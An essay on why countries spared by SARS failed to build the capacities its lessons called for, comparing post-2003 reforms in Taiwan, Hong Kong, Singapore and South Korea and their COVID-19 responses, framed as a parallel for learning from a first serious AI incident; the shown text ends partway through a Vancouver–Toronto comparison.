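# Why countries spared by SARS did not learn from East Asia's experience, and what that suggests about a first serious AI incident

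## The 2003 SARS outbreak and learning from another country's disaster

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, emerged in southern China in November 2002. It reached 29 countries and territories and killed 774 people before health authorities broke the last known chain of infection in July 2003. Almost all the deaths occurred in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. The East Asian places hit hardest rebuilt their defences against epidemics. Most Western countries had a handful of cases and no deaths. Their officials studied the outbreak and recorded its lessons, but when COVID-19, which is caused by a related coronavirus, arrived in 2020, most of these countries lacked the systems those lessons called for.

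Direct learning means changing rules, capacity or habits because of one's own disaster, while vicarious learning means changing them because of someone else's. SARS allows an unusually close comparison of the two, because within a few months the same virus devastated hospitals in some countries and barely touched others. Here, "hit" countries and territories are those where SARS spread locally and killed people, and "spared" countries are those with few or no cases, no sustained local spread and no deaths. The comparison is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a first serious AI accident may also strike one country or one industry, and everyone else would then have to learn from it second-hand.

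### From Guangdong to the world

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. China's Ministry of Health reported 305 cases and five deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003. Ten days later, a Guangdong doctor who had treated some of the patients checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill. He infected at least 12 guests and visitors on the ninth floor, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), a status report from the middle of the outbreak. Fleck's *How SARS changed the world in less than six months* puts the number at 16 or more.

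Travellers from that floor carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, and local visitors took it into Hong Kong's hospitals. In each city it spread first among hospital staff, who wore no protection and did not know they faced a new disease.

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a stronger one on 15 March. A near miss came just before the second alert. A Singapore doctor who had treated SARS patients flew to the United States for a conference, fell ill, and told a colleague by phone about his symptoms before boarding his flight home. The colleague told the authorities, and WHO identified the flight. The doctor and two relatives went straight from the plane into isolation during a stopover in Frankfurt, and they did not spread the disease in Germany. China did not give a WHO team permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April.

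On 5 July WHO took Taiwan off its list of areas with recent local transmission. No known chain of person-to-person spread then remained anywhere, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003).

### Cases and deaths

SARS case counts kept changing for months, so the figures below come from WHO's final table, *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015), which uses data to the end of 2003.

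| Place | Probable cases | Deaths | Imported cases | Health workers among the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | not applicable | 1,002 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | not applicable | 386 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 21 | 68 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 5 | 109 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 8 | 97 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 5 | 1 | 36 |
| United States | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Germany | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
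| United Kingdom | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World | 8,096 | 774 | 142 | 1,706 |

The six affected places account for 7,980 of the cases and 766 of the deaths. Canada's 251 cases grew from five imported cases, and Vietnam's 63 grew from one.

Earlier totals were higher. WHO's *Consensus document on the epidemiology of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) gives 8,422 cases and 916 deaths as of August 2003. Starting in July 2003, Taiwan discarded 325 cases, which accounts for much of the difference. For 135 of them, the laboratory information was insufficient or incomplete, and 101 of those patients had died. In December, the US government's weekly health bulletin, MMWR, still gave a total of 8,098, including 29 American cases, compared with 27 in WHO's final table.

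Some accounts give the UK four SARS cases and others a single confirmed infection. The larger number counts "probable" cases. Under WHO's March 2003 definition, which the Hong Kong SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology* reproduces, a suspect case was a patient with a high fever, a respiratory symptom such as a cough, and either close contact with a SARS patient or a recent trip to an affected area. Signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray were enough to make a suspect case probable, without a laboratory test. By May the UK had four probable cases, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2003). One was a patient from March whom doctors had recognised only on a later review of the clinical findings.

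*Lessons learned from SARS* (Goddard, Delpech and colleagues, 2006) describes how the Health Protection Agency, then England's public health body, handled 368 reports of suspected SARS. The agency at first classed nine as probable cases. Only one patient, a 23-year-old man, tested positive for the virus and later developed antibodies to it. He may not be among WHO's four cases, who were aged 28 to 74. The agency also followed up 136 UK residents who had stayed at the Hong Kong hotel and found antibodies in two.

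Other spared countries also had probable cases without laboratory proof of infection. WHO's consensus document mentions laboratory evidence for only six of 64 probable cases in the United States and eight of 39 in Europe. These countries probably had even fewer real SARS cases than the table suggests.

### Preparedness or luck

WHO credited its alerts with preventing epidemics in most countries with imported cases. In May 2003 it wrote that, after 15 March, every country with imported cases had either prevented further spread or kept it very low through prompt detection, isolation and contact tracing, except in some Chinese provinces. Fleck adds that the anthrax letters of 2001 had left the United States ready to react.

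Shen, Ning and colleagues (2004), in *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003*, put more weight on chance. They traced a chain of 77 patients in Beijing and found that 66 had infected nobody, while four had each infected at least eight people, which they call superspreading events. They write that preparedness may explain part of the difference between countries, but that the absence of a superspreading event was probably the main reason some escaped.

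Their figures give a rough idea of the odds. If every imported patient had a four-in-77 chance of setting off such an event, a country with four patients would see none about 81% of the time, and a country with nine about 62% of the time. The Beijing chain began in a hospital that had not yet started isolating SARS patients, so a country with warning should have done better. Still, a country could avoid an outbreak in 2003 without doing anything especially well, so a clean record is weak evidence that its defences were sound. Luck could also go against a country. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases, called Taiwan "unlucky" because a lapse in infection control at a single hospital had let the outbreak take off.

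### Why isolation could stop SARS

Nobody had a vaccine or an effective treatment for SARS, so health authorities stopped it with old methods, finding and isolating the sick, then tracing and quarantining their contacts. This worked because doctors usually had several days to act before patients became most infectious. According to WHO, infectiousness peaked in the second week of illness, and data from Singapore showed few onward infections when patients were isolated within five days of falling ill. There were exceptions, including anecdotal reports from Canada of transmission in the earliest stage of illness.

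Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this into a general rule. They begin with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many people one patient infects on average when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. To this they add θ (theta), the share of those infections that happens before the patient has symptoms, or without any symptoms at all. Isolating people once they fall ill can only prevent the rest. If isolation blocks a fraction *e* of the transmission from people with symptoms, each patient goes on to infect

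R = R0 × [1 − *e* × (1 − θ)]

others, and the outbreak shrinks when R is below one. With perfect isolation *e* equals one, and the condition reduces to θ < 1/R0. In words, isolation alone can succeed only if the average patient infects fewer than one person before symptoms appear.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues put R0 at 2 to 4 in Hong Kong and θ at less than 11%. With an R0 of 3 and θ at 11%, perfect isolation of the sick cuts R to 0.33, comfortably below 1. Isolation that blocks only three quarters of their transmission leaves R at almost exactly 1. Contact tracing then reduces R further, because people already in quarantine when they fall ill have little chance to infect anyone.

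COVID-19 fails this test. According to the review *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, COVID-19 patients already carry a great deal of virus when symptoms begin, whereas the level in SARS patients peaked 6 to 11 days later. *Zero-Covid Strategy*, an article on China's pandemic policy, cites an estimate that up to 59% of new cases come from people whose infection is latent, mild or without symptoms. This measure is broader than θ because it includes mild illness. But at an R0 of 3, even perfect isolation of the sick cannot stop an outbreak if θ is above one third. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, regard spread without symptoms as a key reason why COVID-19 is still circulating and SARS is not.

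The SARS experience was still of some use against COVID-19. As Thompson and colleagues point out, mass testing can find infected people who feel well, and faster tracing can partly make up for faster spread. Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China all pursued elimination within their borders during the pandemic. To do so, they needed to apply the methods used against SARS faster and on a larger scale, with far more laboratory testing.

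Epidemic planners call this approach containment, which means trying to stop an outbreak by finding cases, tracing their contacts and separating both from other people. In practice it is known as test, trace and isolate. The alternative is mitigation, which accepts that an infection will spread and tries to slow it and care for the sick. The choice depends heavily on which disease the planner expects. Fraser and colleagues estimated θ for pandemic influenza at 30% to 50%, which gives a planner who expects influenza good reason to doubt that isolation will work, whereas containment is the obvious choice for one who expects something like SARS.

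### Four steps, each of which can fail

Learning from a disaster abroad takes four steps. Officials have to notice the event, then draw a lesson from it that applies at home. Someone has to build the staff, laboratories, databases and legal powers that the lesson calls for. Governments then have to maintain them through years without a disaster.

British officials noticed SARS. They learned at four in the morning on 15 March 2003 that a flight was bringing a SARS patient to Europe, and set up a national taskforce in response. The Health Protection Agency sent staff to work with WHO in Geneva and the western Pacific, and its virus laboratory contributed to the team that identified the coronavirus.

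Goddard and colleagues also drew specific lessons. From Toronto they took the rule of thumb that for each SARS case, a health authority should expect to quarantine up to 100 contacts and investigate eight possible cases. They acknowledged that local staff could not record or manage contacts in the agency's database, which would have had difficulty handling an outbreak inside the UK. They said the agency had limited surge capacity, meaning the ability to keep a large team on one incident for a long time. They also noted that contact tracing, quarantine and home isolation had controlled the outbreaks elsewhere. The UK had drafted detailed contingency plans, and they were confident that the lessons would leave it better prepared.

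A contingency plan is evidence that someone drew a lesson, but not that anyone hired the contact tracers. In *Module 1 report*, the first findings of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2024) concluded that British planners had paid far too little attention to a test, trace and isolate system that they could scale up in an emergency. Lost capacity is harder to spot from outside than capacity that was never built, because a plan reads the same after the people trained to carry it out have left.

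### What every country adopted

Countries spared by SARS did join the affected countries in one reform, a revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border outbreaks. WHO proposed the revision in January 2004, and its member states adopted it in May 2005. The old Regulations had required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not cover a new pneumonia in Guangdong. The 2005 Regulations, which took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 countries, cover any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern" and set out the criteria for declaring one. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may qualify, and must keep a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. Each country also had five years from 2007 to develop core capacities for detecting, reporting and responding to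 outbreaks.

The Regulations mainly helped countries notice outbreaks, by making it a legal duty to report a new one. But Hallett observes that governments have little or no incentive to report an outbreak, since doing so risks economic damage and stigma. The Regulations required much less on building capacity. They set no figure for how many tests a country should be able to run or how many contacts it should be able to trace, and a government that fell short faced no penalty.

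## What the places hit by SARS changed afterwards

Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore did much more than the revised Regulations required. SARS had spread through their hospitals while officials were still settling who was in charge, and the reforms addressed both weaknesses. Each government gave a central body the authority to run epidemic responses and paid for capacity, such as isolation beds or laboratories, that would be partly idle between epidemics.

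### Taiwan's command centre

During SARS, Taiwan's central and local governments had overlapping powers and did not coordinate containment, and some hospitals were poorly prepared. Taiwan was also outside the WHO and did not receive critical information, according to Lin, Wu and Wu (2020), in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*.

After the SARS outbreak, Taiwan amended its Communicable Disease Control Act. Article 8 now gives the health ministry, in particular its Centers for Disease Control, sole power to determine and announce a public health emergency. The Act also provides for a Central Epidemic Command Center, a temporary body that coordinates ministries, private organisations, information and supplies during an epidemic.

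After SARS, Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control recruited infection-control specialists, opened a unit to collect and analyse information on infections, and formed a team of 30 physicians to study emerging diseases (Chua, Al Knawy and colleagues, 2021, *How the lessons of previous epidemics helped successful countries fight covid-19*). A new network of designated hospitals helped Taiwan expand to 1,100 beds in negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from escaping, and 21,000 beds in other isolation rooms. Its airports have had infrared fever scanners since 2004.

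This kind of capacity decays if nobody uses it. Taiwan's annual mass influenza vaccination campaign doubles as a drill, according to *Preventing the Next Pandemic* (Pacheco Pardo, Avendano Pabon and colleagues, 2020), a comparison of six East Asian countries and territories. The campaign keeps officials in touch with the clinics and companies they would need in an epidemic.

### Hong Kong's single health protection agency

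SARS infected 386 health workers in Hong Kong, eight of whom died. The Hospital Authority ran the city's public hospitals, and the Department of Health was responsible for public health. The Authority's 43 hospitals provide about 90% of inpatient care, according to *Evolution and Control of COVID-19 Epidemic in Hong Kong*. When SARS broke out at the Prince of Wales Hospital, the Department of Health had no automatic part in decisions about the outbreak. The SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong* recommended that the government close this gap. The committee also found that Hong Kong had no comprehensive laboratory surveillance, and suggested legally requiring laboratories to report their diagnoses.

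The committee published 46 recommendations in October 2003. Its chairs, Sian Griffiths and Cyril Chantler, were British doctors, so Britain had experts who knew Hong Kong's failures firsthand. One of the committee's main proposals was a Centre for Health Protection with "responsibility, authority and accountability" for controlling communicable diseases. The government opened it on 1 June 2004 and appointed local and foreign experts to monitor progress on the other recommendations, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Highlights of Government Anti-SARS Measures*. The centre later became the government's main source of scientific advice on public health.

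Hong Kong also adopted a tiered chain of command and a plan for new infectious diseases with three response levels: alert, serious and emergency. The government moved to the emergency level on 25 January 2020, according to *The Resilience of Social Service Providers and Families of Children With Autism*, a study of the city's social services during the pandemic.

### Singapore's clinics, stockpiles and hospital

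Singapore's health ministry at first managed SARS by itself. According to Kim, Goh and Kang (2022), in *Moving toward a common goal via cross-sector collaboration*, the government then realised it needed other ministries' resources and built a three-tier structure under the Minister for Home Affairs in the middle of the outbreak. *Singapore's Pandemic Preparedness* reports that SARS cost the state an estimated US$4.9 billion.

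Afterwards the government kept a standing crisis group of senior officials from every ministry. It also drew up the Disease Outbreak Response System Condition, a colour-coded alert scale that links each level of danger to specific precautions. Hospitals ran outbreak simulations, and the state stockpiled enough protective equipment and essential medicines to last up to six months.

The government also recruited private family doctors as a reserve. It trains them to pick out high-risk patients, and in an outbreak it activates their clinics and subsidises treatment for anyone with respiratory symptoms. It first used the scheme during the 2009 influenza pandemic and relaunched it in 2015 as the Public Health Preparedness Clinics. The network had 969 clinics during COVID-19, according to *Medical Resource Management in Emergency Hierarchical Diagnosis and Treatment Systems*, and patients paid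 at most S$10 (about US$7.50) per treatment.

New buildings took longer. A national public health laboratory opened in 2009, but the 330-bed National Centre for Infectious Diseases, with its own laboratories, intensive care units and operating theatres, opened only in 2019, shortly before COVID-19. Hospitals built before SARS still had few isolation rooms. Yet *Mapping infectious disease hospital surge threats to lessons learnt in Singapore*, which predates the centre's opening, reports a view from its interviews that "you cannot build a white elephant" on the off chance of needing it. The case for spare capacity was not obvious even in Singapore, where SARS had killed 33 people.

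### The first weeks of 2020

The reforms made a visible difference as soon as news of an unexplained pneumonia came out of Wuhan. The dates below come mainly from Lin and colleagues, the *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (Prime Minister's Office, 2023) and *Behind the Mask*, a history of Singapore's health service.

| Date | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Taiwan | Officials start boarding direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and pneumonia |
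| 2 January 2020 | Singapore | Health ministry decides to screen arrivals from Wuhan and asks doctors to watch for pneumonia in patients who have been to China |
| 15 January | Taiwan | Government places the new disease in Category V of its disease control law |
| 20 January | Taiwan | Government activates the Central Epidemic Command Center |
| 20 January | Singapore | Authorities start isolating sick travellers who have been in China in the past 14 days |
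| 22 January | Singapore | Government sets up a taskforce of ministers |
| 23 January | Taiwan | Government bars residents of Wuhan |
| 24 January | Taiwan | Government bans the export of medical masks |
| 25 January | Hong Kong | Government moves to its highest response level |
| 6 February | Taiwan | Government bars all Chinese visitors |
| 7 February | Singapore | Government raises its alert from yellow to orange as cases with no known source appear |

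Taiwan found its first case on 21 January, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*, and Singapore found its first on 23 January. Each had a national command in place the day before. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January.

Taiwan's government requisitioned masks and rationed them through the national health insurance system. It also budgeted US$6.66 million for equipment and 60 new production lines, and daily output rose from 2.44 million masks on 22 January to 13 million in early March. Around the end of March, Taiwan had 267 known cases, only 40 of them infected on the island, and two deaths.

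Lin and colleagues point to two other reasons for this speed: Taiwan's long exclusion from WHO, which had led it to rely on itself, and its government's suspicion of China. SARS had strengthened both, since in 2003 China had concealed information and WHO had given Taiwan little help, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The effect of SARS is easier to trace in Singapore. The laboratory opened in 2009 developed a test from the virus genome that China published, the new infectious disease centre took a large share of the patients, and the reserve clinics went back into service.

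Taiwan's fast response also curtailed civil liberties. Its command centre decided to publish the names of people in quarantine who had travelled "unnecessarily" to badly affected countries. Lin and colleagues say this decision had no legal basis. They also question whether the law allowed the government to link travel, medical and police records, and note that the people affected had no way to appeal.

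### Public habit

SARS also changed how people behaved, and Hong Kong is the best place to separate this change from what the government did. In his Hong Kong section of the article by Chua and colleagues, Gabriel Leung, a public health researcher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that past outbreaks, especially SARS, made people more willing to follow public health measures and even to demand them. He finds this remarkable in Hong Kong, where the mass unrest of 2019 had left people with little trust in the government.

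In Singapore, by contrast, public trust in the government is high, and the Prime Minister's Office credits that trust for much of the public's cooperation. Memory of SARS probably encouraged cooperation there too, so the two effects are hard to separate. People in Hong Kong took precautions without such trust in officials. Some may even have done so because of their distrust, since people who doubt that the government will protect them have more reason to be careful. However, Leung's account is an experienced observer's judgement, and he does not measure how much of the behaviour came from SARS.

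Pacheco Pardo and colleagues compared only laws, health systems and technology because these are easier to copy than culture or social behaviour. Any wealthy government spared by SARS could have passed a law like Taiwan's or signed up clinics as Singapore did, but it could not have given its citizens the memories people in Hong Kong had of an epidemic that killed 299 people there.

### China's reporting system

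Mainland China also overhauled its laws on public health emergencies and built an electronic system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national authorities. The aim was to keep information from being held up at the local level, as it had been in 2003.

Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, information was again slow to reach China's central government. According to Pacheco Pardo and colleagues, Wuhan's local government at first did not pass on what doctors had found, so the central government could not take charge of the response as the rules intended. They attribute this to a general reluctance to report bad news and to fear of damaging the local economy, and conclude that China had learned the lesson of SARS but failed to apply it.

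China's direct reporting system shortened the route for information but did not remove local officials' reasons for withholding it. Lin and colleagues note that the authorities were also silencing doctors in Wuhan at the end of December 2019, and a doctor who expects to be punished for speaking may not use even a very fast system. Taiwan had learned from the events of 2003 to put little faith in China's reports, and it sent two experts to Wuhan to see for themselves.

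### Singapore's dormitories

Singapore's worst failure of 2020 was in the crowded dormitories where about 300,000 migrant workers lived, and it happened while officials were following procedures they had adopted after SARS in 2003. When the first of these workers tested positive on 8 February, officials applied those procedures and expected them to be adequate, because the prevailing view was that people without symptoms could not spread the virus.

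They also had little information about the workers. Those with coughs and fevers went to various clinics, some run by charities, and nobody combined the records. The manpower ministry did not know which block or room a worker lived in.

Several clusters came to light in Singapore within a week at the end of March. On 5 April the government locked down two dormitories, but the virus reached at least nine more over the next three days. On 7 April the country entered a national lockdown, called the "circuit breaker", that lasted until 1 June.

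Testing was far too limited to find the infected workers. At the start of the pandemic, ten public hospital laboratories could each run about 100 tests a day. At that rate, testing everyone in the dormitories once would have taken ten months. Capacity reached about 60,000 tests a day within a year. By the end of 2020 nearly half the workers had caught the virus, many without ever noticing, and two had died.

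The Singapore Prime Minister's Office acknowledges that the early precautions were insufficient and that officials should have tested samples of workers sooner. It also says that the long restrictions on the workers' movement harmed their mental well-being, and that the government could have eased some of these restrictions earlier. The opposition politician Leon Perera, in his speech *On the COVID White Paper*, called the outbreak "a blight on the report card" of Singapore's response.

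### Where the SARS model misled

The most damaging assumption was that sick people could be recognised before they infected many others. Fever was an easy sign to spot at the onset of SARS, as Leo and Toh (2021) explain in *COVID-19 Threat*, but some 20% to 40%, or more, of people infected with COVID-19 never had symptoms. The fever scanners that Taiwan and Singapore relied on at airports could not detect them.

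The same problem weakened contact tracing. Although researchers at Harvard University called Singapore's tracing "a gold standard of near-perfect detection" in February 2020, tracers could take up to four days to find and quarantine all of a patient's close contacts. That was usually soon enough for SARS, but a contact with COVID-19 could infect others during those four days while feeling well. Singapore later cut the time to less than a day and a half with a phone app, wearable tokens and a digital check-in system.

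SARS had also spread largely in hospitals, so Singapore's preparations concentrated on hospitals. Its mask stockpile was sized for medical needs and for emergencies such as air pollution from forest fires, and was too small for everyone to wear a mask every day. Partly for that reason, and partly because WHO gave the same advice, the government told healthy people they did not need masks. It lost some public trust when it reversed this advice in April 2020, after its own investigations found that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Planners had also assumed that an epidemic would last a few months and that Singapore could keep buying supplies abroad, as it had in 2003.

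The health ministry's top civil servant, Chan Yeng Kit, admits in *Behind the Mask* that officials carried over assumptions from SARS about symptoms, temperature checks and the incubation period. But he adds that without the SARS plans "we would have been fumbling around".

Hong Kong suffered from a different gap in the SARS experience. The 2003 epidemic ended within months and without a vaccine, so it offered no guidance on how to stop relying on containment once a vaccine existed. For two years the city kept most infections out, and in March 2021 Leung could cite a newspaper's verdict that its quarantine arrangements were the best in the world. But residents who had learned from SARS to avoid infection had not acquired a habit of vaccination, and many old people remained unvaccinated. Because so few residents had caught the virus, these old people had no immunity from infection either.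 When the Omicron variant broke through in early 2022, they died at very high rates.

Singapore used its time better. It ordered vaccines before the trials had finished, offered them first to health workers and then to older people, and sent teams to the homes of those who could not travel. By late August 2021, 80% of the population was fully vaccinated, and the hospitals later withstood the Omicron wave, though under considerable strain. Singapore had officially recorded 1,711 deaths by the end of 2022. The health ministry estimates that another 2,000 people died of undiagnosed infections or of complications.

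In his *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health* (2024), Singapore's health minister argued that East Asian and Western countries had made the same kind of mistake. He said that East Asian countries had responded as if to SARS and Western countries as if to a bad influenza season, and that both approaches proved unworkable. He is right that tracing and isolation could not eliminate COVID-19 for good, but the East Asian mistake did less harm. Singapore's tracing and isolation slowed the virus until vaccines arrived, and when its SARS procedures fell short, it had laboratories, tracers and clinics to expand.

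## South Korea and Canada: what direct experience did and did not teach

South Korea and Canada do not fit a simple division between an experienced East Asia and an inexperienced West. SARS barely touched South Korea, but it killed more people in Canada than in Taiwan or Singapore. South Korea's disaster came twelve years later, when Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadlier coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, killed 38 people there.

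South Korea did badly against MERS in 2015, so East Asian culture and closeness to China were not enough to prepare it, though it did well against COVID-19 in 2020. Having suffered an outbreak was not always enough either. Canada had been through SARS, which Vancouver handled far better than Toronto, yet the country was poorly prepared for COVID-19.

### MERS in South Korea, 2015

According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, South Korea responded to SARS by founding the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2004, and the agency added a crisis response division in 2007, after WHO called for national pandemic plans. From June 2013 the country also had a national MERS team and ran mock drills at quarantine stations and with local governments. But these preparations did little to help a local clinic recognise MERS in a traveller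 who fell ill after getting home.

*The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reconstructs how the outbreak began. The first patient was a 68-year-old businessman who built greenhouses and travelled to the Middle East about every two months. He felt well when he landed in South Korea on 4 May 2015. He developed a fever on 11 May and went to a clinic in Asan the next day.

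On 15 May he moved to Pyeongtaek St. Mary's Hospital, where he spent two nights in a double room. He left without improving and saw a doctor at another clinic, who referred him to a larger hospital. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul had no room for him that day and admitted him on 18 May. When staff there asked about travel to the Middle East, he mentioned Bahrain. The hospital reported him as a suspected case on 19 May, and a laboratory test confirmed MERS on 20 May, nine days after his first symptoms.

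By then he had been in contact with 742 people, 672 of them at Pyeongtaek St. Mary's, and had infected 28. The 28 were 11 patients, 13 relatives, carers or visitors, and four medical staff. The doctor at the second clinic, who also caught the disease, later told reporters he had never heard of MERS.

Health officials then quarantined too few of the man's contacts, and several people he had infected carried the virus to other hospitals. One of them, patient 16, had been at Pyeongtaek St. Mary's for a colonoscopy. According to *Hospital Outbreaks of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, Daejeon, South Korea, 2015*, he spent 22 to 28 May in a hospital room in Daejeon with three other patients and a carer, then moved to a second hospital, which isolated him on 30 May. He infected 23 people, and patient 14 infected 85. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, attributes 153 of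 the 186 cases to five patients.

Crowded wards and emergency rooms made this easier, as did patients having to go from hospital to hospital to find a diagnosis or a bed. The government made matters worse by refusing for more than two weeks to name the affected hospitals, so the public did not know which ones to avoid and doctors elsewhere did not know which new patients to suspect. Critics attacked the government's response as secretive and lacking in strategy (Feitelson, Plaut and colleagues, 2022, *Learning from others' disasters*).

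Testing was another bottleneck. The disease agency ran every MERS test itself until 30 May, when it brought in 17 regional public laboratories. Five commercial laboratories joined on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. But the regulator had not approved any MERS test kit, so the private laboratories had to use research products, and officials lost time deciding which were accurate and safe enough. Authorities quarantined 16,693 people before the outbreak ended, and South Korea lost an estimated US$2.6 billion in tourism revenue. The final death toll was 38, though early accounts give 36.

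### Emergency approval of private tests

South Korea's parliament set up a special committee on MERS in July 2015, held nine hearings and called hospital directors to testify. The government then gave the disease agency more authority and an emergency operations centre staffed around the clock by full-time epidemiologists. Parliament also amended the infectious disease law to include a provision on disclosing information during an outbreak, in direct response to the secrecy about hospital names.

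The reform that mattered most in 2020 was emergency use authorisation, which lets the regulator temporarily allow a test kit that has not gone through normal approval. The United States had passed its own version in 2004, after the anthrax letters, and Korean medical experts recommended copying it at a meeting on 1 July 2015, while the outbreak was still under way. South Korean officials took much of the design from the American law, which had been available for more than ten years, but they adopted it only after their own laboratories had run into the problem it solves, which gave them a reason to act.

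The agency first used the new power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika test kits. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, write that securing Zika kits, recruiting private laboratories and getting them testing took about 60 days. In 2020 the same steps took 10 days, partly because officials could reuse the procedures they had worked out for Zika.

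The agency also prepared for a disease nobody had seen before. In 2018 it created a laboratory task force for outbreaks of unknown cause, which drew up testing procedures for five groups of symptoms. On 17 December 2019, two weeks before Wuhan announced its pneumonia cases, the task force held a tabletop exercise that focused partly on a new coronavirus. The exercise showed that the agency needed a test able to detect any human or animal coronavirus. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* (Kim, Kang and colleagues) describes how the task force added such a test to its procedures in early January. The task force used this test to find the country's first COVID-19 patient.

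### From a railway station to mass testing

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from their Lunar New Year holidays to a conference room in Seoul's main railway station. A senior official told them the country urgently needed a test, and promised to approve one quickly, according to The Japan Times (2020).

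| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2020 | Task force decides how to test suspected cases from Wuhan |
| 20 January | Agency confirms the first case |
| 24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories can run the general coronavirus test |
| 27 January | Officials meet the test makers |
| 28 January | Agency invites applications for emergency approval |
| 29 January | Agency publishes its own test method for manufacturers to use |
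| 4 February | Regulator approves the first commercial kit |
| 7 February | 47 medical institutions start testing |
| 18 February | Agency reports a case connected to the Shincheonji Church in Daegu |
| 20 February | Testing of about 9,000 church members begins |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can together run about 20,000 tests a day |

South Korea approved test kits quickly, but only after screening them. The disease agency and a society of laboratory doctors compared each kit with the agency's own test, and recommended only those that performed at least as well. By late May, companies had applied for approval of 64 products and the regulator had authorised six, according to the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (2020). Laboratories also had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could start testing.

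Commercial laboratories joined the testing 14 days after the first confirmed case in 2015, compared with 18 days in 2020. But by the time they joined in 2015, MERS had already spread through several hospitals. In 2020 they started 11 days before the Daegu church outbreak was detected, and they were testing for a virus that scientists had identified only a month earlier. South Korea ran 44,768 MERS tests in all of 2015, a number it had the capacity to run in little more than two days by March 2020.

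The United States and South Korea both issued their first emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 test on 4 February. Three weeks later, the United States had tested 425 people and South Korea more than 35,000. Kim attributes this gap to the different disasters that led to the two countries' emergency authorisation laws. The American law grew out of a bioterrorist attack and concentrated on getting drugs and vaccines to people quickly, while the Korean law grew out of the MERS outbreak, which spread because doctors had not identified the sick. The Korean law was so closely tailored to MERS that it covered only medical devices such as test kits, and not new vaccines, which South Korea was slow to authorise.

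South Korea had also left some reforms unfinished. *COVID-19 in South Korea* mentions that the country had not built the specialist infectious disease hospitals planned after MERS, and that the disease agency was still part of the health ministry. The agency became independent only after COVID-19 had struck. Mass testing did not prevent a serious outbreak either. In the first six months of the pandemic, South Korea had 5.61 deaths per million people, about 19 times Taiwan's rate. However, Feitelson and colleagues found that the rate in Israel, which had no experience of SARS or MERS, was more than seven times South Korea's.

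### Culture and closeness to China

South Korea's culture and its closeness to China were much the same in 2015 as in 2020, so they cannot explain why it handled MERS and COVID-19 so differently. They were also much the same in 2003, when SARS was spreading nearby, yet the preparations South Korea made afterwards proved inadequate in the first serious outbreak it faced, in 2015. Its record at that point was like that of a country spared by SARS. It had a new agency, written plans and drills, but it had no ready way to use private laboratories, and a doctor on the front line did not know the name of the disease.

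Closeness to China may still have helped South Korea in January 2020. Park, Kim and Lee, who work for the disease agency, write that the agency expected the virus to arrive at any time because of the heavy traffic between the two countries. That probably explains some of the urgency at the railway station. It does not explain why the officials had a legal way to approve a test kit within days, or why they had already practised using it. Many Koreans were also used to wearing masks against air pollution, which made it easier to get them to wear masks against a virus but did not help with testing.

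MERS does not fully explain South Korea's response, because other things had changed since 2015. The country had a different government, and its biotechnology companies could make test kits domestically. Park, Kim and Lee acknowledge that relying on imported kits would have taken substantially longer. A country with the same law but no such companies could not have tested on this scale so early. Still, the main steps of early 2020 can be traced to specific failures in 2015: the shortage of approved kits, the late use of private laboratories and the missed first diagnosis. British health officials also took an interest in the Korean outbreak, but they had no such failures of their own to correct.

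### Vancouver and Toronto, 7 March 2003

Canada offers a comparison between Vancouver and Toronto. On 7 March 2003, five days before WHO's first global alert, two men with undiagnosed SARS reached hospital within about three hours of each other, one in each city. The judge Archie Campbell led Ontario's inquiry into the outbreak, the SARS Commission. *Vancouver*, a chapter in its final report, follows both cases almost hour by hour.

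The Vancouver patient, a 55-year-old man, had stayed at the Hong Kong hotel where the Guangdong doctor infected other guests. He went straight from the airport to his family doctor, who called an ambulance and warned Vancouver General Hospital that a very sick man was on his way. Staff isolated him in a curtained cubicle within five minutes and took full respiratory precautions within about fifteen. He was in a negative-pressure room in less than three hours. None of the 148 hospital workers involved in his care developed symptoms.

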